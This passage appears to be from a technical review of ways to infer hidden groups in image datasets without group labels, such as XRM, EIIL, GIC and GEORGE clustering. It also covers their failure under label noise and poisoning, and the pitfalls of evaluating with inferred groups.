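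They combined each class with the marks to form groups and trained with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy with these inferred groups was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% with the recorded groups. Across these two datasets and two text datasets, it averaged 80.4% with the inferred groups and 80.6% with the recorded ones. *Just Train Twice* averaged 58.9% in the same comparison when it had no group labels for tuning.

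XRM works only if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. Pezeshki and colleagues built two tasks with images of digits in which colour was the core feature and shape the spurious one. XRM followed by group DRO scored 40% and 57% on them, while ordinary training scored 75% and 85%.

Memorisation can also indicate which group an image belongs to. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains a network on Waterbirds until it converges, blurs every training image, and marks the images whose predicted class changes. The blur, about a tenth of the image wide, removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour. According to Kumar, the network classifies aligned images by a shared rule but has to memorise the conflicting ones individually, which makes those predictions fragile.

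A simpler possibility is that blurring removes more information about a bill or a foot than about a lake, so a network that uses both bird and background would rely more on the background. Predictions would then flip mostly for birds on the unusual background, even if the network had memorised nothing. Kumar's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The method uses errors in either case, because a converged network gets nearly every training image right, and in a two-class task a flip is therefore usually a mistake on the blurred image.

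Kumar then trained a new network, sampling equally from the inferred groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, but reached 89.7% with the true groups. The results come from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not test other blur widths or compare the method directly with others.

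The methods mark quite different parts of Waterbirds. The figures for *Just Train Twice* are approximate because they come from the reported composition of its error set. The figures for the trees cover test images in the hard part of their own class.

| Group | *Just Train Twice* | Kumar | Garg and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 0.1% | 7.3% | at most 7.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 37% | 70.7% | 82.2% |
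| Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 69.6% | 74.4% |
| Waterbirds on water | 13% | 3.5% | at most 10.5% |

Kumar's method marks 462 images, of which 169, or 37%, are bias-conflicting. It catches more of the minority images than the error set in *Just Train Twice* does, but they make up a smaller share of the images it marks, because it also marks 7.3% of the landbirds on land, or about 255 images. Kumar argues that this does little harm, since giving extra weight to a majority image is less harmful than missing a minority one.

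### Searching for the partition or the attribute

A partition can also come from an explicit search. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, or EIIL, look for two "environments", which are sets of training examples that each contain both classes. The idea behind invariant learning is that a core feature should have the same relationship with the label in every environment. If $\Phi(x)$ is a model's representation of an example, this means

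$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h.$$

EIIL keeps a reference model fixed and searches for the two environments that violate this condition most. Suppose the reference model represents only the background, and that $e_1$ contains all the aligned birds and $e_2$ all the conflicting ones. Among the images with water, $e_1$ then contains only waterbirds and $e_2$ only landbirds, so the expected labels differ as much as possible. Creager and colleagues prove that this split violates the condition maximally. It also separates the background model's correct predictions from its errors.

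The search gives each example a probability of belonging to $e_1$ and adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent. It maximises how strongly the loss in an environment would change if the model's outputs were rescaled by a common factor. This was too slow on 269,038 online comments, so the paper used a shortcut that sorts examples with similar model confidence by their labels. The resulting environments corresponded to the reference model's errors and correct predictions.

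On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% with the inferred environments and to 84.6% with the true groups. Reference models that weren't fully trained worked better, as one would expect if they relied more on the background.

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier for the missing attribute itself. Their method, GIC, needs a comparison dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions. It looks for a predicted attribute $\hat a$ that is closely related to the label in the training data but has a different relationship with it in the comparison data:

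$$\max\ \ I(y; \hat a) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information $\hat a$ gives about the label, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how much the relationship between $\hat a$ and the label changes from the training data to the comparison data, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the classes are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of training images but only 50% of comparison images. If $\hat a$ is the background, the divergence is about 0.49. If $\hat a$ is the type of bird, it equals the label in both datasets and the divergence is zero. In practice, Han and Zou replace the mutual information with a cross-entropy loss that is easier to calculate. For unlabelled comparison data, they use the images' representations in place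 of the labels.

The inferred group is the pair $(y, \hat a)$. Training pushes $\hat a$ towards the label $y$, so the examples where they disagree are again the errors of a label classifier. The objective trains this classifier to rely on the spurious feature.

Han and Zou describe comparison data as easy to obtain, because it can be a validation set, a sample of unlabelled test data, or a non-uniform resample of the training set. But the method depends on what differs between the datasets. If the correlation is equally strong in both, the divergence can't distinguish the background from the bird, and a resample unrelated to the background will change the correlation only by chance. If the comparison data has more labelling errors, even the core feature's relationship with the label will appear to change.

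### Mislabelled, poisoned and difficult examples

The purity formula treats the reference model's departures from the spurious rule as the only source of contamination. A wrong label has the same effect even if the model follows the rule perfectly. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, at random, and that the model uses only the background. It makes an apparent error on every correctly labelled conflicting image and every mislabelled aligned one. The share of genuine minority images in the error set is therefore

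$$\frac{(1-\eta)(1-\rho)}{\eta\rho + (1-\eta)(1-\rho)},$$

which is the same formula with $\eta$ in place of $\epsilon$. With 5% of the labels wrong and a 95% correlation, half of the error set is mislabelled. Making the reference model more biased won't remove these images.

Held-out predictions don't reliably separate mislabelled examples from bias-conflicting ones either. Pezeshki and colleagues note that an existing method finds wrong labels using a very similar signal, confident mistakes on held-out examples. Nam and colleagues point out that networks learn randomly labelled examples late in training, as they do bias-conflicting ones. If a songbird mislabelled as a waterbird in Waterbirds is in a forest, a background classifier will call it a landbird. This counts as a mistake, so the final network will train harder on the wrong label.

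Creager and colleagues varied the amount of label noise in a coloured-digit task. Colour matched the label in 85% of the training images on average, while shape matched it in every image except those with a flipped label. With 25% of the labels flipped, colour was the better predictor, so the reference model learned colour. EIIL then scored 68.4% on a test set where the colour correlation was reversed, compared with 13.8% for ordinary training. With fewer than 10% of the labels flipped, the reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed. A model that uses shape errs mainly on images with flipped labels, so partitioning the data by its errors discourages the final model from using shape. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a hand-coded colour classifier, EIIL did well at every noise level.

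An attacker can create the same confusion deliberately through data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data to make a model misbehave. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested *Just Train Twice* on Waterbirds under three kinds of poisoning attack. The error set contained between 98% and 100% of the poisoned examples, about 95% of the waterbirds on land, between 35% and 39% of the landbirds on water, and about 5% of the remaining images. Even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, the error set contained nearly as many poisoned examples as waterbirds on land. Giving the whole error set extra weight strengthened the attacks, in one case raising the success rate from 0% to over 97%.

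They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a rule based on loss can't distinguish minority examples from poisons. Some poisoning defences use a related signal for the opposite purpose, to discard examples that look like outliers. These defences removed minority examples along with the poisons, and in one case worst-group accuracy fell from 55% to 41%. Combining a defence with a group method didn't resolve the conflict.

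A model's errors also include rare or inherently difficult examples. In the digit task with few eights, Garg and colleagues' tree put 71.4% of the eights in the hard part of their class. For benign skin lesions, the hard part contained 47.3% of those without a coloured patch. On the lesions that had needed a biopsy, the tree's AUC was 0.880, compared with 0.875 for ordinary training, so separating the errors hardly helped with this difficult subclass. When XRM was tested on ordinary photographs of planes and deer, the held-out pictures it got wrong were less typical than those it got right. Pezeshki and colleagues identify background colour as the spurious correlation there, but an unusual picture may also be hard for other reasons.

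The time at which the errors are collected affects how many difficult examples they include. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, study a simplified network in which the spurious and core features have strengths $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$, and a share $\alpha$ of the examples is aligned. They prove that if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

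there is an early period when the loss at the expected output is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every aligned example and above it for every conflicting one. This is the loss of a guess between two classes, so the expected errors in this period are exactly the conflicting examples, however clear or obscure their core features are. At $\alpha = 95\%$, the spurious feature only has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. Outside this period, a difficult core feature can also cause errors.

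Early losses therefore contain little information about core difficulty. A common bird on an unusual background can look harder than a strange bird on a common background. Fazla and Hashemi address this by training two networks. The first gives extra weight to low-loss examples after every epoch, much as Nam and colleagues' biased network does. They then freeze it and add the logarithm of its predicted probabilities to the second network's outputs, which pushes the second network to learn what the first missed. Summing each network's losses over training gives every example a score for the difficulty of its spurious feature and another for the difficulty of its core feature. An easily recognised waterbird on land should have a high spurious score and a low core score. A mislabelled waterbird might score high on both, so the scores could help distinguish these cases.

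### Why a model's own errors can't evaluate it

If an evaluator treats the test images a classifier gets wrong as a group, the classifier's accuracy is always 0% on that group and 100% on the remaining images. Worst-group accuracy is therefore 0% for every classifier that makes at least one mistake, whether it uses only the background or fails on a single blurry photograph.

Comparing a second classifier with the first on the first one's errors can be more misleading. Suppose classifiers A and B are each right on 90% of the test images and err independently. On A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 90%. On B's errors, the scores are reversed. Someone who trained B after A could truthfully report that accuracy on A's "failure group" had risen from 0% to 90%, even though B is no better than A. Even retraining A with a different random seed would probably produce some apparent improvement, because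 two training runs rarely make exactly the same mistakes.

Groups based on a model's predictions rather than its errors avoid the automatic zero, but they still depend on the model. Garg and colleagues use such groups to decide how many times to split their tree. They group the validation images by the part the tree predicts for them, such as "hard landbird", and take the lowest accuracy of any part. All the images in a part have the same predicted class, so this accuracy is the share of those predictions that are right, not the share of a true group that the tree recognises. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the measure still ranked versions of the tree from different points in training much as true worst-group accuracy did, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.92. The correlation was only 0.43 on the digits with few eights, where an ordinarily trained model already classified most eights correctly,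 so the hard part didn't closely match the rare digit.

Taking the errors from a separate model also means that the model being tested no longer scores zero on them automatically. In XRM, neither twin trains on the validation images, and the final model is a third network. If that network still relies on the background, it will tend to repeat the twins' errors, and if it doesn't, it can classify many of those images correctly. Its accuracy on the marked images is therefore informative, although wrong labels among them distort it. Suppose 2% of all labels are wrong and a model that uses only the background marks the images. Then 28% of the marked images are mislabelled, and a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only 72% on them.

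Two networks can also fail on the same images because those images are hard, particularly if the networks have the same design and similar training data. Pezeshki and colleagues compute all their worst-group test scores on groups recorded by people, so their evaluation doesn't rely on inferred groups. On a dataset without recorded groups, a model's low score on another model's errors shows that both fail on some of the same images, but it doesn't show the cause.

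## Inferring groups by clustering a model's internal representations

A classifier's mistakes provide only one piece of information about each training image, whether the prediction was right. The model's internal representation of the image contains much more. In a ResNet-50, it has 2,048 numbers, and some of them may depend on the background even when the prediction is correct. GEORGE, a method that Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020 and revised in 2022, uses these representations to cluster the training images within each class and treats the clusters as the missing subclass labels. It then uses the clusters to estimate worst-group accuracy and to train a new network with group DRO.

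GEORGE is based on a simple model of how the data arises. Every example has hidden yes-or-no attributes, such as the type of bird and the background, and each combination of values is a subclass. The attributes, plus Gaussian noise, determine a vector of features, which an unknown function turns into an image. The label depends on only some of the attributes. Reversing the unknown function would recover the features, and each subclass would form a separate Gaussian cloud of points. GEORGE substitutes the network's representation for these features, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already observed that networks trained on broad classes can separate the subclasses within them.

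### The algorithm

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the class labels with ERM, and record the activations of its penultimate layer for every training image.
2. Compress these activations to one or two numbers per image.
3. Within each class, fit a clustering model with 2, 3 and so on up to 10 clusters, and keep the number that gives the highest silhouette score.
4. Split each cluster into five pieces, and keep the pieces that form better clusters than before.
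5. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Assign the validation images to the same clusters, and keep the version of the network with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

The compression in step 2 usually uses UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). UMAP links every example to its nearest neighbours (ten in GEORGE) and gives closer neighbours stronger links. It then places the examples as points in a plane and moves the points until strongly linked ones are close together and the others are further apart. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances, so a wide gap in the plane doesn't necessarily mean a wide gap in the original representation.

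The clustering model is a Gaussian mixture, which treats the points of a class as drawn from $k$ bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre, spread and share of the points. Fitting the model means finding the centres, spreads and shares that make the observed points most probable. Each point is then assigned to the distribution that most probably produced it.

A mixture model returns $k$ clusters even if the data has no groups at all, so GEORGE needs a way to choose $k$. The silhouette score compares two distances for each point $i$. One is $a_i$, its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and the other is $b_i$, its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster:

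$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

A point with $a_i = 1$ and $b_i = 4$ scores 0.75, so it fits its cluster well. A point with $a_i = 2$ and $b_i = 2.2$ scores 0.09, so it could almost as easily belong to the other cluster. GEORGE averages the scores within each cluster before averaging over clusters, which gives a small cluster as much influence as a large one.

Sohoni and colleagues included step 4, over-clustering, because they saw that standard methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these are often the rare subclasses that matter most. When a cluster is split, a piece becomes its own cluster if its points score higher than they did before the split and it has at least a minimum number of points. Without such filters, adding clusters can lower worst-digit accuracy. On the digits with few eights, training with 2, 5, 10, 25 and 100 clusters per class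 gave worst-digit accuracies of 95.0%, 96.3%, 95.9%, 94.4% and 90.8%. The last figure is below the 93.9% of ordinary training.

GEORGE can also compress the activations in a simpler way. In a two-class task, the final layer's decision depends on a single direction in representation space, at right angles to the boundary between the classes. If $r(x)$ is the representation of an image and $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the final layer's weights for the two classes, the position along this direction is

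$$t(x) = \frac{(w_1 - w_0)\cdot r(x)}{\|w_1 - w_0\|}.$$

Sohoni and colleagues call this number the loss component, because an image far on the wrong side of the boundary has a high loss. They used it for Waterbirds and CelebA. They skipped over-clustering on these datasets because it produced strange splits with only one number to split on.

On the two running examples, GEORGE uses neither UMAP nor over-clustering. It orders the images in each class by how strongly the network favours the correct label and divides this ordering into clusters, so it closely resembles the error-based methods. The main difference is that the line between clusters doesn't have to be the decision boundary, so a cluster can include images that the network only just got right. Sohoni and colleagues call it "arguably surprising" that this works, and explain that rare subclasses in such datasets have far higher error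 rates than the others.

A reviewer of Sohoni and colleagues' paper found the clustering step "somewhat intricate" and asked how much the results depended on its details. One such detail is the choice of network. On the digits, a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, separated the subclasses clearly, but a simpler fully connected network separated them much less. The method takes a moderate amount of computing time. On Waterbirds, clustering took one minute and each of the two training runs took about an hour and a half.

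### Calling a cluster a majority or a minority

Clustering doesn't identify which groups are majorities and which are minorities. One can call the largest cluster in a class the majority and the small ones minorities, or call the cluster with the lowest accuracy the minority, on the assumption that the network fails where the spurious correlation doesn't hold. GEORGE needs neither label, because group DRO raises the weight of whichever cluster has a high loss. *Let Samples Speak* treats an example as part of the minority if its representation is closer to another class's average than to its own class's. This separates the groups only if the spurious feature is strong enough.

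Identifying a minority group by size and by accuracy can give different results. In the skin lesion data, benign lesions with and without a coloured patch are about equally common, so size doesn't identify a minority, but accuracy does because the network does worse on lesions without a patch.

A cluster can be small and have low accuracy without being defined by a spurious attribute. In the digit task, 60% of GEORGE's runs split the sevens into two clusters with different styles of handwriting. The smaller one often consisted largely of sevens with a bar through the stem, and accuracy on it was below 90%. But a crossed seven is just an uncommon way of writing a seven. The network probably did badly on crossed sevens because the training data had few of them. GEORGE also often subdivided the lesions with patches by the colour of the patch. The patch is spurious, but its colour may make no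 difference to the classifier.

Before calling a cluster spurious, someone has to identify the feature its members share, check that the network's predictions depend on that feature, and decide that it isn't part of what the label means.

### Why an accuracy gap implies some separation

There is good reason to look for subgroups in a model's representations, because the network computes its prediction only from them. If two subclasses of the same class have the same distribution of representations, the network must be equally accurate on both. Any difference in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ.

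Sohoni and colleagues make this argument in words, and a short inequality makes it precise. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of representations in the two subclasses, and let $S$ be the set of representations that the final layer assigns to their shared class. The accuracies are then $A_1 = P_1(S)$ and $A_2 = P_2(S)$, so

$$|A_1 - A_2| = |P_1(S) - P_2(S)| \ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_2),$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a network gets 97% of waterbirds on water right and 60% of waterbirds on land, the distance between them is at least 0.37.

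The network's errors already provide a rough way to tell the subclasses apart. Sohoni and colleagues give the example of two equally common subclasses that the network classifies with 90% and 60% accuracy. The first subclass then makes up 60% of the images the network gets right, and the second makes up 80% of those it gets wrong. Guessing the first subclass for every correct prediction and the second for every error would identify the subclass 65% of the time.

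This does not guarantee distinct clusters, for several reasons. The most basic is that two distributions can differ and still overlap so much that their mixture has a single peak. Suppose the loss component is normally distributed in both subclasses with a standard deviation of 1, and the decision boundary is at 0. A subclass with 97% accuracy is then centred at 1.88 and one with 60% accuracy at 0.25, so the centres are 1.63 standard deviations apart. A mixture of two normal distributions with equal spread has only one peak whenever their centres are at most 2 standard deviations apart, whatever the share of each subclass. The data can therefore have no visible clusters even when the subclasses differ in accuracy by 37 points.

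As with error sets, the separation is harder to use when a group is rare. If 5% of waterbirds are on land, and accuracy is again 97% for waterbirds on water and 60% for those on land, only 41% of the misclassified waterbirds are on land.

A clustering algorithm that looks for the clearest clusters may also divide the class by species or pose, if the representation varies more with these than with background. The inequality ensures only that some set of representations is more common in one subclass than in the other.

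Finally, the inequality applies to the data used to measure the accuracies. A network that has memorised its training set has no accuracy gap there, so the argument doesn't show that its training representations separate the groups, even if the groups' test accuracies differ widely. This may partly explain why GEORGE does better on Waterbirds and CelebA when the first network has a strong penalty on large weights, which limits memorisation. Sohoni and colleagues say that the penalty pushes examples further apart along the loss direction.

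### What the Gaussian-mixture theorem proves

Sohoni and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, training without subclass labels can work about as well as training with them. The proof doesn't require anyone to identify the subclass of each example, which would be impossible where subclasses overlap. Instead, every example in a class counts towards every subclass of that class, with the weight

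$$w(x, c) = \frac{p(x \mid z = c)}{p(x \mid y)} = \frac{P(z = c \mid x, y)}{P(z = c \mid y)},$$

where $z$ is the subclass and $y$ is the class that contains subclass $c$. Suppose waterbirds on land are 5% of waterbirds, and a particular image has a 20% chance of being one of them. Its loss then counts with weight $0.20/0.05 = 4$ towards the average for waterbirds on land, and with weight $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$ towards the average for waterbirds on water. With the true probabilities, these weighted averages are unbiased estimates of the subclass losses.

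Let $R(f)$ be the loss of classifier $f$ on its worst subclass, and let $\hat f$ be the classifier that minimises the estimated version of this loss from $n$ examples. The theorem states that, with high probability,

$$R(\hat f) - \min_f R(f) \ \le\ \tilde O\big(1/\sqrt{n}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. In words, the extra loss from training on a finite sample shrinks at the same rate as it would with the true subclass labels.

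The conditions are strict:

- Each subclass has its own distinct Gaussian distribution in feature space, and the algorithm has access to that space.
- The number of subclasses is known.
- A particular algorithm for learning Gaussian mixtures estimates the distributions, on different examples from those that train the classifier.
- The loss is bounded, and neither the loss nor the classifier changes too abruptly.

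In practice, GEORGE departs from most of them. It works with a learned representation, chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, and uses all the data for both stages. It also assigns each example to a single cluster, because this worked better than weights in preliminary experiments.

The proof also requires more accurate estimates when a subclass is rare. If every estimated distribution is within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the true one, the error in a subclass loss is at most about $3M\epsilon/\pi_{\min}$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\pi_{\min}$ is the estimated share of the smallest subclass. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, or 56 images. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of $M$ would require $\epsilon$ below about 0.0004, which is unrealistic with so few images. The true error may be much smaller than this bound, but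 the theorem doesn't explain GEORGE's results on real data.

### How well the clusters match the intended groups

Precision and recall measure how well a cluster matches a known subclass. Precision is the share of the cluster's examples that belong to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass's examples that are in the cluster. Sohoni and colleagues repeated the clustering with several trained networks and looked for the cluster that best matched each poorly performing subclass in the training set. The table shows the precision and recall levels that the best cluster reached and the share of runs in which it reached them. BiT is a network trained on a very large collection of general images.

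| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Blond men, BiT representations | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Eights | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Biopsied benign lesions | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |

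High recall alone doesn't show that a cluster isolates a subclass, since a cluster containing the whole class would have a recall of 1. At the stated levels, the cluster for waterbirds on land contains about 51 of the 56 such images, but also about 217 images of waterbirds on water, so it covers nearly a quarter of the class. Its precision of 19% is almost four times the subclass's 5% share of the class, so the cluster is informative, but most of its images still show waterbirds on water.

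The cluster for blond men is even less pure. Only about 1,200 of its roughly 8,700 images show men. With BiT representations, the cluster shrinks to about 1,000 images, and more than 900 of them show men, but it misses about a third of the blond men.

A likely reason for the difference is that GEORGE's own network had learned to detect blond hair, and the clustering used only its loss component. A blond woman in poor light and a blond man can have the same value of $t$, although their faces look different. BiT's representations aren't specific to hair colour, and GEORGE clustered all 2,048 of their numbers, this time with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

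On the other datasets, BiT's clusters matched the poorly performing subclasses less well than the default clusters did, and the eights never formed a cluster of their own. A user without group labels would also have had trouble choosing between the two representations. BiT's clusters had a much lower silhouette score on every dataset, so GEORGE's automatic criterion would have rejected them even on CelebA, where they were better. Compact, well-separated clusters don't necessarily match the groups of interest. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that a small validation set with subclass labels could be used to choose, but the method was meant to avoid such labels.

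### The biopsy cluster

Sohoni and colleagues expected the benign skin lesions to separate into those with and without a coloured patch, and they did. Combining all the clusters of lesions without patches recovered that subclass with a precision above 0.99 and a recall above 0.97. The most useful result was a subclass they had not expected. In 70% of runs, the lesions without a patch formed more than one cluster. Diagnostic records showed that at least 77% of the lesions in one cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in each of the others.

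The network had never seen those records, so something in the photographs must distinguish many of the lesions that doctors found difficult. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 on all benign lesions without a patch, and 0.875 on the biopsied lesions. A clinic that chose a decision threshold from the overall figure would be misled about the difficult cases. The direct effect would be more false alarms than expected, rather than the missed cancers that Sohoni and colleagues warn of, because they define the subclass as benign lesions and compare it with all the malignant ones.

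Finding the subclass didn't make it easier to classify. After retraining on the clusters, the AUC on biopsied lesions was 0.876, practically unchanged. Group DRO with the true patch labels couldn't significantly reduce even the training loss on lesions without a patch, which is further evidence that these lesions are inherently hard to classify.

### Measuring worst-group accuracy with clusters

Without group labels, one can report the accuracy on the worst cluster and hope it is close to the accuracy on the worst group. Sohoni and colleagues compared these two accuracies, weighting the test images to match the training proportions.

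| Dataset | Network | Average | Worst cluster | True worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Waterbirds | GEORGE | 95.7% | 78.3% | 76.2% |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | GEORGE | 94.6% | 70.8% | 53.7% |
| Digits with few eights | ERM | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Digits with few eights | GEORGE | 97.9% | 93.5% | 95.7% |

For the ERM networks, accuracy on the worst cluster clearly shows a problem that average accuracy doesn't. But it overstates accuracy on the worst group by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and 16.4 on CelebA.

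The main reason is dilution. If a share $\pi$ of a cluster belongs to the minority group, the cluster's accuracy is

$$A_{\text{cluster}} = \pi A_{\min} + (1-\pi) A_{\text{other}}.$$

Suppose 20% of a cluster's examples come from a minority group that the network classifies with 60% accuracy, and the network classifies the other 80% with 97% accuracy. The network's accuracy on the whole cluster is $0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 97\% = 89.6\%$. The cluster's error rate of about 10% therefore hides the minority group's error rate of 40%.

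The measured error on Waterbirds is smaller than this example suggests. If the worst cluster is the one that best matches waterbirds on land, with a precision of about 0.19, then a cluster accuracy of 76.8% implies an accuracy of about 80% on the other birds in it, much lower than expected for waterbirds on water in general. For CelebA, the same calculation gives about 59% for the blond women in the cluster. Clustering by the loss component groups images near or beyond the decision boundary, so the majority examples in these clusters are unusually difficult, and their errors partly offset the dilution.

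The formula also predicts a smaller error when the minority is more common. In the unweighted test set, half of the waterbirds are on land, instead of 5%. This makes the odds that a waterbird in the cluster is on land 19 times higher and raises precision from 19% to about 82%. With the accuracies above, the cluster should score about 66%, three points above the true 63.3%. In the 2020 version of the paper, Sohoni and colleagues report that without weighting, the cluster's accuracy was within 2 points of the true accuracy. The error of a cluster-based estimate thus depends on how common the minority is in the test data, which an evaluator without group labels doesn't know.

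Dilution also hides improvements. Sohoni and colleagues suggest comparing worst-cluster accuracy before and after retraining to estimate how much the worst group has gained. On Waterbirds, true worst-group accuracy rose by 12.9 points, but worst-cluster accuracy rose by only 1.5. If a group makes up 19% of a cluster and gains 12.9 points, the cluster gains about 2.5 points if nothing else in it changes. The estimate was much closer on CelebA, where the worst cluster gained 14.1 points and the worst group 13.4. With a precision of 0.14, the men could account for only about 2 of those 14.1 points, so the two figures agree partly by luck, because the women in the cluster must have gained a similar amount.

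Accuracy can also be lower on the worst cluster than on the worst group. On the digits, this happened because of the crossed sevens, which the recorded subclasses don't separate from other sevens. It also happened on CelebA with the BiT clusters, where the ERM network scored 33.9% on the worst cluster and 40.3% on all blond men. The cluster was almost entirely male but left out about a third of the blond men, and the network was probably more accurate on those. An estimate from clusters can therefore be higher or lower than the accuracy on the worst intended group.

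### Retraining on the clusters

Retraining with group DRO on GEORGE's clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 90.7% and 89.3%, so GEORGE closed about 47% of the gap on Waterbirds and 27% on CelebA. When the clusters came from BiT representations, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 87.3%, but average accuracy fell to 91.5%.

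Impure clusters can help because group DRO only has to give the minority more weight than it would otherwise have. Suppose Waterbirds has two clusters per class, and group DRO settles on equal weights for all four. The cluster for waterbirds on land gets 25% of the total weight. Only 19% of that goes to actual waterbirds on land, so they get 4.8% of the total, compared with 1.2% in ordinary training and 25% with the true groups. *SAGE* (2026), which clusters CLIP representations and generates extra images for rare clusters, found a similar benefit on photographs of cats and dogs, even though its clusters matched the spurious attributes poorly.

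Precision and recall for the smallest group don't fully predict worst-group accuracy after retraining. In the 2020 version, the default clusters had a precision of 0.13 and a recall of 0.90 for blond men, and the BiT clusters had 0.15 and 0.98. Despite these similar scores, Sohoni and colleagues report worst-group accuracies after retraining of 52.4% with the default clusters and 86.0% with the BiT clusters. The non-blond class may explain the difference. According to the 2022 revision, BiT clusters separated non-blond men from non-blond women with about 95% accuracy, while the default clusters identified the groups poorly in both classes. If non-blond women form their own cluster, group DRO can penalise a network that classifies them as blond because they are women.

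GEORGE's gain on CelebA with its default clusters may have causes other than the clusters. Sohoni and colleagues also ran group DRO with whole classes as groups, and with random groups of the same sizes as the true ones, and both did better than default GEORGE. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, so giving more weight to the blond class already helps blond men. Group DRO also used a strong penalty on large parameters, which the ERM network in the comparison didn't have.

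Some of the remaining gap on Waterbirds comes from how GEORGE chooses which version of the network to keep. It keeps the version from training that does best on the worst validation cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues chose by true worst-group accuracy instead, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.8%, while that of ordinary training rose from 63.3% to 68.8%. Choosing by worst-cluster accuracy without weighting the validation images gave GEORGE 83.3% and required no group labels. This works better because minority images are more common in the unweighted validation set, so their clusters are less mixed with majority images.

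Wrong labels limit this method, as they do the error-based ones. When Sohoni and colleagues mislabelled some training images, GEORGE still did better than ordinary training as long as each class had fewer mislabelled images than images in its smallest subclass. The gain was 3 points of accuracy on the digits and 4 points of AUC on the lesions, and it required discarding small clusters. Beyond that limit, a cluster of mislabelled images can be larger than a real subclass. They didn't test mislabelling on Waterbirds or CelebA, whose smallest groups are only about 1% and, by their count, 3% of the data.

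### GEORGE in recent comparisons

GEORGE is still a baseline for methods that don't use group labels. Garg and colleagues compare it with their neural classification trees and with *ExMap*, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In the coloured digits, each of the five classes has its own colour, and 99.5% of the training images have their class's colour.

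| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Few eights | Coloured digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 40.3% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 76.4% |
| *ExMap* | 92.5% | 84.4% | 96.7% | not reported |
| Neural classification trees | 88.0% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 72.9% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 90.7% | 89.3% | 96.8% | 78.5% |

GEORGE is far behind the newer methods on the two photographic datasets but does better on the digits, where it beats the trees in both tasks. On the coloured digits it comes within about two points of group DRO with the true groups, although the groups with unusual colours average only about 13 training images each. Colour is probably the strongest feature in that network's representation, and clusters can match it closely.

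Garg and colleagues took GEORGE's figures from earlier papers, so the results reflect those papers' networks and settings. The figures are also for GEORGE's default version. With BiT representations, GEORGE reached 87.3% on CelebA, which is higher than both newer methods in the table. It reached 83.3% on Waterbirds with an unweighted validation set, which would reduce its deficit to the trees from about 12 points to about 5.

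## Other sources of clusters, and tests of whether a found group is real

GEORGE clusters a network's representations, one class at a time. Other methods cluster all the classes together, cluster something other than the representations, or search directly for images on which the model fails. Each choice makes some groups easier to find, and all of these methods can return meaningless groups.

### What else researchers have clustered

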